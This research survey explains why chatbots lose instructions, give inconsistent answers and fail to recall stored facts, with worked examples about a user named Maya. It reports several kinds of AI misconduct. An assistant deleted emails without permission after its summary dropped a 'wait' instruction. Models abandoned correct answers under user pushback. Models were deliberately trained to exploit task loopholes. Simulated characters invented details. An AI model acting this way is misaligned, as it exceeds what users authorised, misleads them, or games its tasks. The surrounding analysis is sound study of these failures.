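| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules for doing it properly. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) similarly argues that summaries in general keep the gist and lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. A summary of Maya's conversation would probably still mention a dinner on Sunday. It is more likely to omit her allergy, which works like an instruction to avoid something, though these studies tested instructions and not facts about a user's life.

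The losses add up over a long session because each new summary starts from the last one. Salle and colleagues also gave three models a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth left out 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

Losing an instruction when a conversation is summarized can have serious consequences. Wang and colleagues asked an assistant to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the conversation was summarized. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

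### What helps

Repeating the facts is the simplest remedy, but it helps only partly. The GPT-4o figures in this table are averages over code, database, software-command and maths tasks, and the figures for the other two models cover maths only.

| Remedy | Model | Split conversation | With the remedy | Same facts in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message repeats all earlier facts | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 65.3% | 90.9% |
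| A last message restates everything | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 90.9% |
| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Further training | Phi-4 | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |

The last column also shows why a fresh start works better than a reminder. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the chatbot to list everything they have told it, then paste that list into a new chat, which omits the earlier wrong answers. The 90.9% score came from a complete list that the researchers wrote in advance. A list written by the chatbot may leave something out, so it is worth checking before starting again.

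Training can remove most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to hold back or ask a question when information is missing. This alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 55.6%, so answering too early was only part of the problem. The second stage, similar to the training in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, taught the model to answer at the end of a split conversation more like an unchanged copy given all the facts in one message. The method closed 75 to 100% of the gap on five models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

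By contrast, four fixes that needed no training, such as telling the model to wait for all the facts, helped little or made things worse. The main test of the trained models used only about 100 maths problems, with simulated users who never changed their minds. Accuracy was similar in a small extra test in which users corrected false information. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on the largest models.

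For long sessions, the most effective remedy is to keep the user's instructions separate from the summary. In the email experiment, restating the instruction after the summary cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. Wang and colleagues then had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a list, and attach it to the summary. This preserved 90 to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the chatbot followed the instructions 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. But the tool only adds to its list, so an instruction that the user later withdraws would stay on it.

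*You don't need long context* (2026) proposes keeping the whole conversation in a record outside the context window and letting the model look up what it needs. This avoids the information loss from summarising a summary, but the model has to detect that something is missing before it looks. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the model where to find it, scores on their long tasks did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on one of them.

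## Why does the same question get different answers in different conversations?

Maya's two chats about rice were short, so the chatbot had little earlier text to lose track of, yet it told her four days on Monday and one day on Thursday. Random sampling, server load, her wording, a sceptical follow-up or a model update could each have changed the answer. Stored notes about her could also have changed it, but we assume for now that the software kept none.

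### Random sampling

When the software draws each token, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula. If the model assigns token i a score zᵢ, the probability of drawing that token at temperature T is

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, and at zero the software takes the most likely one.

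How often two chats agree depends on how the probability is spread over the possible answers. If answer i has probability pᵢ, two fresh conversations both give it with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the probability that they agree on some answer is

A = Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the 70 to 30 split in Maya's answers about rice, this gives the 0.58 calculated earlier. The table shows how temperature changes that figure if a single token decides between the two answers.

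| Temperature | Probability of the likelier answer | Probability that two chats agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real answers contain many tokens, and the software makes a random choice at each one, so replies differ much more in wording than in substance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B the same prompts. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

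True-or-false questions remove differences in how answers are worded. *AI gets a D*, from Washington State University, describes how the university's Mesut Cicek and his colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT ten times whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journal papers. The answers were consistent only about 73% of the time, according to Particle News' *WSU led study finds ChatGPT inconsistent on scientific true or false*. Some hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones, the least consistent result possible with two answers.

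### Differences that remain at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so identical requests should get identical replies. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. They got 80 different replies, according to Berkowitz in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference*. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then split at token 103, where some placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and others in "New York City".

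The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its chips split long sums in different ways depending on the size of the batch. When the server is busy, the calculations for a user's request are therefore rounded slightly differently, although nothing from other people's messages enters the reply.

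Rounding differences rarely matter at any one token. But if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, rounding can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different word. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs of replies had almost no further run of tokens in common.

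Counting distinct texts overstates the problem, because replies can differ in wording but agree on the facts. The replies about Feynman first differed over whether to say Queens or New York City, and Queens is part of New York City. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that at temperature zero, answers vary only on the few items where the model rates two options almost equally. If Maya's chatbot gave four days a 70% probability and the alternative 30%, rounding would almost never change its answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that short answers are less likely to vary because they have fewer tokens that could change.

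Developers can't always set the temperature, however. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. In the paper's test, DeepSeek R1 received the same problem twice at a nominal temperature of zero and gave the same final value, but with different working.

### The wording and the order of options

Maya probably didn't type the same words on Thursday as on Monday. If one wording gives the answers probabilities pᵢ and another gives them qᵢ, two chats agree with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. For example, if there are only two possible answers, and "four days" has a probability of 0.7 under Monday's wording but 0.4 under Thursday's, the chats agree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. At temperature zero they never agree, because the likelier answer has changed. Removing randomness can therefore make a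 model more sensitive to wording, as with the 2015 model that said it was a lawyer when asked one way and a doctor when asked another.

Listing the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order can change the answer. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) had two systems, Jev and Laya, sort short texts into categories, then shuffled the list of categories. Jev changed its choice in 6 to 20% of comparisons, and Laya in 62 to 77%. Some answers would have changed even without shuffling, so a fair test also repeats the original question unchanged. For Jev, shuffling moved 6 to 17% of the probability from some categories to others, while repeating the question moved 2 to 4%. Laya was not given the repeat test.

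Larger models seem to give more stable answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reordered the answer choices in a political questionnaire and found that models with 7 to 8 billion weights were sensitive to the order, while models with 70 billion or more were robust to it.

An irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) placed neutral remarks before questions, such as a line about tourists visiting a castle before a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers to each original question with 30 answers after such remarks. Across 26 models, the answers that shifted least were the most likely to be right.

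### "Are you sure?"

Users often question an answer without offering new evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If Maya challenged the chatbot on one day but not the other, that alone could explain the two answers.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a more careful test on eleven recent models. Each model judged whether the action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong. The researchers then replayed the exchange with one added line from the user and asked for the verdict again. As a control, they did the same without the added line. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed with the line than without it, in percentage points.

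| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model that keeps its answers under one kind of pressure may change them under the other, and the models' rankings for the two kinds were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its answers under either.

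Pressure from an opposing opinion has the largest effect where a model's verdicts already vary. Huang and Zhang drew 21 verdicts per story before applying any pressure. This effect was about 40 points larger on stories where those verdicts were split than on stories where all 21 agreed. Even where all 21 agreed, pressure made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 17.5 points more often.

The stories come from a dataset that labels each one with a consensus verdict, but Huang and Zhang do not treat those labels as the truth, so their figures count changed verdicts, not mistakes. Factual questions allow a test of whether pushback helps. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. A challenge then changes accuracy by

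(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only when a is below c / (c + k), the rule that *Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses. Measurements in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) show how low that threshold can be. A small Qwen model abandoned 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, and a small Llama model abandoned 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. Challenging either of them would improve accuracy only if it were right less than a quarter of the time.

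Larger models can respond better to challenges. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model redid the calculation when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working. *Room to Reconsider* concludes that the balance between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones depends on how long a reply the model may write before it commits to a final answer. For short factual answers, however, *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that challenges with no content lead models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones, and that the persuasive part of a user's objection is the specific answer it names.

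### Silent updates

Sometimes the chatbot has changed between two chats. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without matching public disclosure. A new system prompt, a new safety filter or a rule that sends some requests to a different model would count, even if the weights stayed the same.

A model's public name often doesn't identify a fixed version. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on how well they disclose such changes. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering today is the one described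 in its safety documents.

Outsiders can still detect many changes to a model service. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten companies, for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Because batching makes these vary a little from request to request, they averaged several readings and tested whether the average had shifted by more than chance would explain. They found 37 likely changes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. But it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many of the 37 changes may have had no effect that a user would notice.

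Operational errors can also change the answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of a service's requests.

### Facts and opinions

When a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong. On questions of taste or value, differing answers don't prove an error and may be harmless. Measurements don't consistently show that factual answers are more stable than answers about taste or value.

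| Question | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on Scrum, a way of managing software projects | 5 | Each model's total score varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points |
| Whether research supports a business hypothesis | 10 | Consistent about 73% of the time |
| Whether an action in a short story was wrong | 21 | All 21 verdicts agreed on 73 to 93% of stories, depending on the model |
| Which option to choose in a medical dilemma | 10 | About 3% of choices differed from the model's usual one |
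| What to do in a nuclear crisis | 5 | Models mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices on 24% of prompts |

The exam result, from *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), somewhat overstates the models' consistency, because a total score stays the same when a model gains one question and loses another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the source of the crisis result, found that the share of prompts on which a model's choices varied ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. On a different set of prompts, about the spread of nuclear weapons, every model gave the same answer in all five runs at least 97% of the time.

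Both kinds of question can be stable or unstable, and how close the decision is seems to matter more. Most of Huang and Zhang's stories have an obvious verdict, but how well the evidence supports a business hypothesis is often a matter of degree. Models also differ. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models ten times how a described person would answer two survey questions, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The models were predicting someone else's opinion at a low temperature, so these scores don't show how stable their own opinions are.

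### Does a model whose answer moves hold an opinion?

Researchers who think models have real preferences point to tests of rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical dilemmas in which each option favours a different value. The researchers reworded the descriptions of those values, at the extreme replacing every word, and gave each version to each model ten times. On average the models departed from their usual choice less than 9% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% seen with no rewording. Their choices changed sharply when the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of the text, which suggests the models were responding to meaning rather than surface wording.

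The opposing argument is that models' preferences change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared rewording a question with changing the context in which the model is deployed. Changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10%, and context moved the models' rankings about three times as far. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values a model favours in a short answer can differ from those it favours when it writes out many arguments. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to 62 political questionnaire items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 between the official wording and a paraphrase, yet some models' overall political positions changed substantially.

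On this evidence, the effect of wording alone is a weak argument that large models lack opinions, since even *LLMs Contain Multitudes* treats it as incidental noise. The effect of context is a stronger argument. People also speak differently at work and at home, so a model could have a view and still vary somewhat with its setting. But a view that reverses because a developer has put the same model in a different product looks more like part of a role.

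Wu and colleagues suggest treating a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, which fits how these systems learn from many speakers. On that account, a model that condemns an action in 21 draws out of 21 has something close to an opinion about it. If its answers split 70 to 30, it has a stable tendency, and reporting either answer as its opinion would be misleading. Pushback is another test, because people usually expect someone with an opinion to keep it until given a reason to change it. On the moral stories, Claude Opus 5 mostly passes this test and GPT-5 mini does not.

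### Voting

The simplest remedy for random variation is to sample several answers and keep the most common one. Suppose the software answers Maya's question five times, in separate copies of the chat, and shows her the majority answer. If each copy says four days with probability 0.7, the probability that at least three of them do is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

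Two chats that both use this voting method then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, up from 0.58. With 25 samples, the likelier answer wins about 98% of the time and agreement rises to about 0.97, but the company has to generate 25 answers for every one it shows. Voting doesn't help when two answers each have probability 0.5, because the chats still agree only half the time, however many samples they use.

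Voting also favours the more likely answer even when it is wrong. If the correct day has a probability of 0.3, the majority of five answers will be right only 16% of the time, so Maya's answer would be more stable but less often correct.

Agreement among samples is still useful as a warning. Wu and colleagues scored measures of agreement by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement over repeats of one prompt scored 0.86 on simple arithmetic problems but only 0.58 on high-school statistics, where it is weak evidence that an answer is right. Their own measure, which also varies the surrounding text, scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.60 on the statistics.

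### Deterministic serving

A company can remove the rounding differences by making its chips add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When He and colleagues did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. However, the method is slower. In a separate test quoted in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with a first version of the method and 42 after improvements.

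Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34%. With the fix, 50 identical requests always produced the same output, instead of up to 18 different ones. Gond and colleagues object that a single request needing exact repetition can slow everyone else's. In their test, adding one such request to ten ordinary ones cut the server's output by more than half, from 845 to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* (August 2026) reports a method 15 to 324% faster than making every calculation independent of the batch.

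LMSYS's version can also fix the random draws, so that the same request always gets the same reply, even at a higher temperature. This does little for most users. Maya would have to send exactly the same text, after the same system prompt, to the same version of the model, and if she changed one word, she could get the other answer. LMSYS recommends it for finding faults and comparing models, where developers need exact repetition.

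### Consistency training

Developers have to change a model's weights to make it less sensitive to wording and pressure. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models directly to give the same answer when only the phrasing or an irrelevant detail about the user changes, while still letting the models use relevant details.

Google DeepMind researchers tried two versions of this idea. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with a plain question and recorded the model's own answer. They then added a misleading hint, in which the user says they prefer a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. The second version works on the network's internal activity h instead of its words. It minimises the average of

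‖h(question with hint) − h₀(plain question)‖²

over the layers of the network and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, where h₀ is the activity before training. The table gives results on a general knowledge test.

| Model | Training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Accuracy without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| | On answers | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| | On internal activity | 82.4% | 77.7% |
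| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| | On answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| | On internal activity | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Gemma improved considerably, while Gemini, which was already harder to mislead, gained at most three points and lost a little accuracy. The training answers had to come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. They didn't test whether either method makes answers agree when the same question is simply asked again, or whether it helps when the user objects after the model has answered.

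The method also assumes that the answer to the plain question is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their experiments on harmful requests they kept only cases where the model had originally refused.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults, such as confirming users' wrong sums or exploiting loopholes in a task. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both of Google DeepMind's. The training usually made models exploit loopholes less but made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

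The two results are compatible, because Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, while Africa and Mani began with models that had already learned to agree with mistakes. Africa and Mani argue that training for consistency weakens behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. They recommend that developers audit such training before using it in critical systems.

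## How does an external memory store what the user said and bring it back?

Training can make a model's answers steadier, but it can't supply the fact that Maya is allergic to peanuts. For a new chat to take her allergy into account, software has to save that fact and later copy it into the context window. This takes up to five steps: deciding what to save, storing it, retrieving it, using it in the reply, and revising or deleting it when it stops being true.

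A fact can get lost at any of these steps. Maya's allergy hasn't changed, so it needs no revision, but the other four steps have to work. If, for illustration, each one succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, her allergy will shape the reply only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### The first chatbots to keep notes

In 2021, the best-known chatbots could handle only one short conversation at a time. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) noted that BlenderBot and Google's Meena read at most 128 tokens, and that the public datasets for training such bots contained conversations of 2 to 15 turns.

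They therefore collected Multi-Session Chat, in which two people talk over as many as five sessions. The first session of each conversation came from Persona-Chat, where crowdworkers had played characters described in a few sentences. For each later session, the researchers asked a pair of workers to pretend that between one hour and seven days had passed and to catch up. Because a new worker could take over a character between sessions, other workers summarized the important points about each speaker from each session for the newcomers. The 4,000 training conversations have three or four sessions, and about 1,000 more, for validation and testing, have five. A conversation averages 1,614 tokens, so a bot with a 128-token limit could process about 8% of it.

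Xu and colleagues then trained BlenderBot further on these conversations and gave it a memory. After each turn, a second network, the summariser, reads the conversation and adds a one-line summary to a store if the last message contains new personal information. "I'm allergic to peanuts" should produce a line, and "Ha, that's so true" should not. Before each reply, a third network scores the stored lines for relevance to the current conversation and passes the top few to BlenderBot.

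To test this, crowdworkers played a character in a fifth session with each bot. They marked which of the bot's replies referred to topics their character had raised before, then rated how engaging the bot was out of 5. Each bot took part in about 80 conversations.

| Version of BlenderBot | Replies that mention the partner's earlier topics | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reads 128 tokens | 14.5% | 3.14 |
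| Trained on Multi-Session Chat, reads 128 tokens | 21.8% | 3.29 |
| Trained on Multi-Session Chat, reads 1,024 tokens | 22.5% | 3.47 |
| The same, with notes and retrieval | 33.8% | 3.65 |

The bot with notes was rated 0.51 higher than the original bot, but the notes account for only about a third of that. Training on the new conversations raised the rating by 0.15, reading more of the history added 0.18, and the notes added another 0.18. The notes had a clearer effect on how often the bot brought up its partner's interests, though the workers marked only whether a reply referred to an earlier topic, not whether it got the topic right.

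Notes improved perplexity only slightly. On fifth sessions, the bot that read 1,024 tokens of raw history scored 9.16 and the best version with notes scored 9.07. The difference was a little larger on the opening message of a session, at 8.09 against 7.87, because people tend to open by picking up something from last time. A window of 1,024 tokens already covers much of a 1,614-token conversation, so this data was a weak test of notes. Xu and colleagues argued that the main advantage comes with longer histories, since a bot that retrieves from a store never has to drop the beginning.

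### Deciding what to write

The summariser has to judge whether a message will matter later, without knowing what the user will ask. Human annotators wrote nothing for 42% of turns. A summariser trained on all their examples wrote nothing for 62%, because that was the most common answer in its training data. Xu and colleagues corrected this by leaving out most of those examples during training. When they kept only 5% of them, the summariser wrote nothing for 29% of turns. Writing too much did less harm on this data than writing too little, since the bot predicted session openings slightly better with this summariser than with the one trained on all the examples (a perplexity of 7.44 against 7.68).

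Current systems usually have a large language model choose what to store. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory service that processes messages in pairs, typically one from the user and one from the chatbot. The model also sees a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair, and lists the facts worth keeping. The context matters because people leave things out. If the chatbot asks about allergies and Maya answers "just peanuts", her message alone doesn't show whether she eats peanuts or avoids them.

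In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the chatbot's own model decides when to save information, and does so by calling memory functions listed in its system prompt. When the context window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning that old messages will soon be removed, so the model can save important information first. At 100%, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and adds their content to a running summary.

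Any system that extracts facts in advance has to guess which ones will matter later, and *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) calls this process inherently lossy. Suppose Maya says she's cooking for eight on Sunday because her parents are visiting. An extractor might save the dinner but not the parents, and the note won't help a month later when she asks for ideas for another visit from them. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) makes the same criticism of Mem0, which searches only the extracted facts and so can't retrieve anything the extractor missed. Zhu and Wu built a competing system, but their criticism follows from Mem0's published design.

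A system could instead learn what to write by seeing which notes turn out to be useful. In Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, one small model decides whether to save each message and another decides which saved note, if any, to use in a reply. When a note is saved, a model judge gives the decision a provisional reward. If the second model later uses the note, the first model's reward becomes

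r = r_provisional + λ · r_reply

where r_reply is the judge's score for the reply that used the note and λ is a weight. With a provisional reward of 0.6, a reply scored 0.8 and λ = 0.5 (illustrative numbers), the decision to save earns 1.0 instead of 0.6. Over time the first model should learn to save the kinds of message that pay off.

On Multi-Session Chat, with GPT-4o writing the replies, this system's output overlapped with the human replies more than Mem0's did, and about as much as GPT-4o's did when it read the whole history. The scheme also undervalues facts that are rarely needed but very important. Maya may go months without asking for a recipe, and until she does, the system earns only the provisional reward for saving her allergy.

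### Storing it

The simplest store is the transcript, and current models can read long ones. Chhikara and colleagues tested this on conversations of about 26,000 tokens. The model answered questions more accurately when it read the whole conversation than when it read Mem0's notes, but it took a median of 9.9 seconds per answer, compared with 0.7 seconds when it read about 1,800 tokens of notes. For someone who has been chatting for a year, the added accuracy isn't worth the delay, and a longer transcript also contains more text that can distract the model from the sentence it needs.

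MemGPT keeps several stores, an arrangement borrowed from computers, which hold current work in fast memory and everything else on disk. A small block of notes about the user and the chatbot's persona always stays in the context window. Outside the window, one database holds every past message and another holds longer texts. A running summary of older messages loses detail, but the model can still search for the originals.

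*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) stores facts as a graph, in which people, places and things are points and each fact is a link between two of them. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", where "loves" links Kendra to the shoes. Zep also keeps the original messages and connects each fact to the message it came from, so a developer can check the fact against what the user wrote. Before adding a new person or thing, it searches for existing points with similar names and uses a language model to judge whether they are the same, so that "my sister" and "Anna" aren't stored as two people.

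According to Chhikara and colleagues, who sell the rival service Mem0, Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens for a 26,000-token conversation, while Mem0's notes took up about 7,000. They attribute the graph's size to Zep storing a full summary at every point in the graph as well as facts on the links.

A store can also lose the context of a fact. If the software saves Maya's remark as "dinner on Sunday" and retrieves the note three weeks later, the note refers to the wrong Sunday. Zep avoids this by using the date of each message to turn phrases such as "next Thursday" into calendar dates. Chronos saves events as a subject, a verb and an object with a start and an end date, so a vague phrase such as "recently" becomes a range of dates instead of a single, falsely precise day.

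*Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes the date on a note from the period for which the fact holds. A note dated 2 March that Maya lives in Leeds doesn't show whether she moved there that week or was born there. *SodaMem* (2026) therefore stores when the user mentioned something, when it happened, and the period for which it is true. It also keeps no lasting fact without the passage that supports it. Agent Zero Memory applies a similar rule, attaching to each note its origin, its creation date and a pointer to the evidence. The origin label shows, for example, whether a fact was taken from a conversation or inferred by the system, which is useful when a stated fact and an inferred one disagree.

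### Retrieving it

Most systems find notes by comparing embeddings. The software computes one for each note when it saves the note, and another for the user's message when it arrives. It then measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Sentences on related subjects have similar directions, so a search using a question about recipes can return a note about diet even if they share no words. Attention over profile lines in the 2018 persona models worked in much the same way, but with five lines instead of thousands.

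But a note can be on the same subject as a request without being useful. Suppose a user types "Suggest a dinner recipe" and the software returns the top two of these three notes (the numbers are illustrative).

| Note | Similarity | Recency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am vegetarian" | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| "I eat fish now" | 0.74 | 0.9 | 1.64 |
| "My sister is vegan" | 0.79 | 0.5 | 1.29 |

Similarity alone returns the vegetarian note and the sister's diet, so the model doesn't receive the note that the user has started eating fish. Adding a score for recency brings back the fish note but also the sister's diet, so the model may leave out the cheese to suit the sister, who isn't coming to dinner. No weight on recency removes the sister's diet from the two results. The vegetarian note outscores it only when the weight is below 0.075, and the fish note outscores it only when the weight is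 above 0.125.

Without the vegetarian note, the two remaining notes also don't rule out chicken, even though many vegetarians who start eating fish still don't eat meat.

The idea of combining several scores comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a town of 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Each character had a growing list of observations, and the software chose which ones to show the model by

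score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each memory when it is saved. Cleaning a room got 2 and asking someone out on a date got 8. Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six days and falls to 0.03 after a month. The importance rating is meant to help the software retrieve old but serious facts, such as a peanut allergy.

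This formula can cause trouble in a chatbot in two ways. The clock restarts whenever the software retrieves a memory, so if it looked up "I am vegetarian" for last week's recipe, the outdated note counts as recent. The software also rescales each ingredient before adding them, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the store held only the dinner notes, similarity and recency would then add up to 1.125 for the note on the sister's diet and 1 for each of the other two, so the least useful note would come first. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, with its equal weights.

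Embeddings also handle names and rare words badly, because they capture the general subject of a sentence. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well. Zep runs three searches: one by embedding, one by keyword, and one that follows links outwards through the graph. Zhu and Wu's system lost 1.2 points on a standard memory test when it used only embeddings, and 1.8 when it used only keywords. Chronos addresses the same problem by storing two to four paraphrases of each event that avoid the original words. For example, it also stores "Bought Fitbit" as "picked up a fitness tracker", so a search for either phrase will find it.

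Maya's request for a noodle dish is harder than any of these cases, because noodles and allergies are different subjects and a search for similar text may rank her allergy below a dozen notes about pasta. One solution is to let the model search more than once. In Chronos, the software picks 15 past messages from the 100 closest matches and gives them to the model, along with the messages before and after each one. A second, smaller model gives it a description of the kind of information the question calls for, and it can then run its own searches until it has enough. A model that works this way might search for "allergies" before suggesting any food, but only if it generates that query. MemGPT's permanent notes are more reliable, since a fact that is always in the window needs no search. But the space for them is limited, and the more notes it holds, the more they compete with one another.

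When retrieval fails, the system gives no error message. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness" in systems like MemGPT, where the model has no indication that a fact is in storage and so never searches for it. The reply is a little worse, and no log records why. A user who mentioned a peanut allergy and then gets a recipe with peanuts can't tell whether the software failed to save the allergy or failed to find it.

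Searching by date causes errors because people misremember when things happened. Someone may ask about a restaurant they mentioned "two months ago" when it was three. A strict date filter would discard the right note, so SodaMem instead raises the ranking of notes from around the stated time.

### Using it in the reply

A retrieved note is more text in the context window, and the model may overlook it, misread it or add to it. The characters in *Generative Agents* did all of these. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's party, but the software hadn't retrieved his memory of hearing about the party, so he said he wasn't sure there was one but would talk to her there if it happened. Isabella correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another character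 described a neighbour called Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

The characters rarely invented things outright. When the researchers asked them whether they knew one another, 6 of 453 answers (1.3%) were made up. More often, they added made-up details to a real memory, which is harder for a user to notice because the part they can check is correct. The characters ran on GPT-3.5, and current models are much better at keeping to the text they are given.

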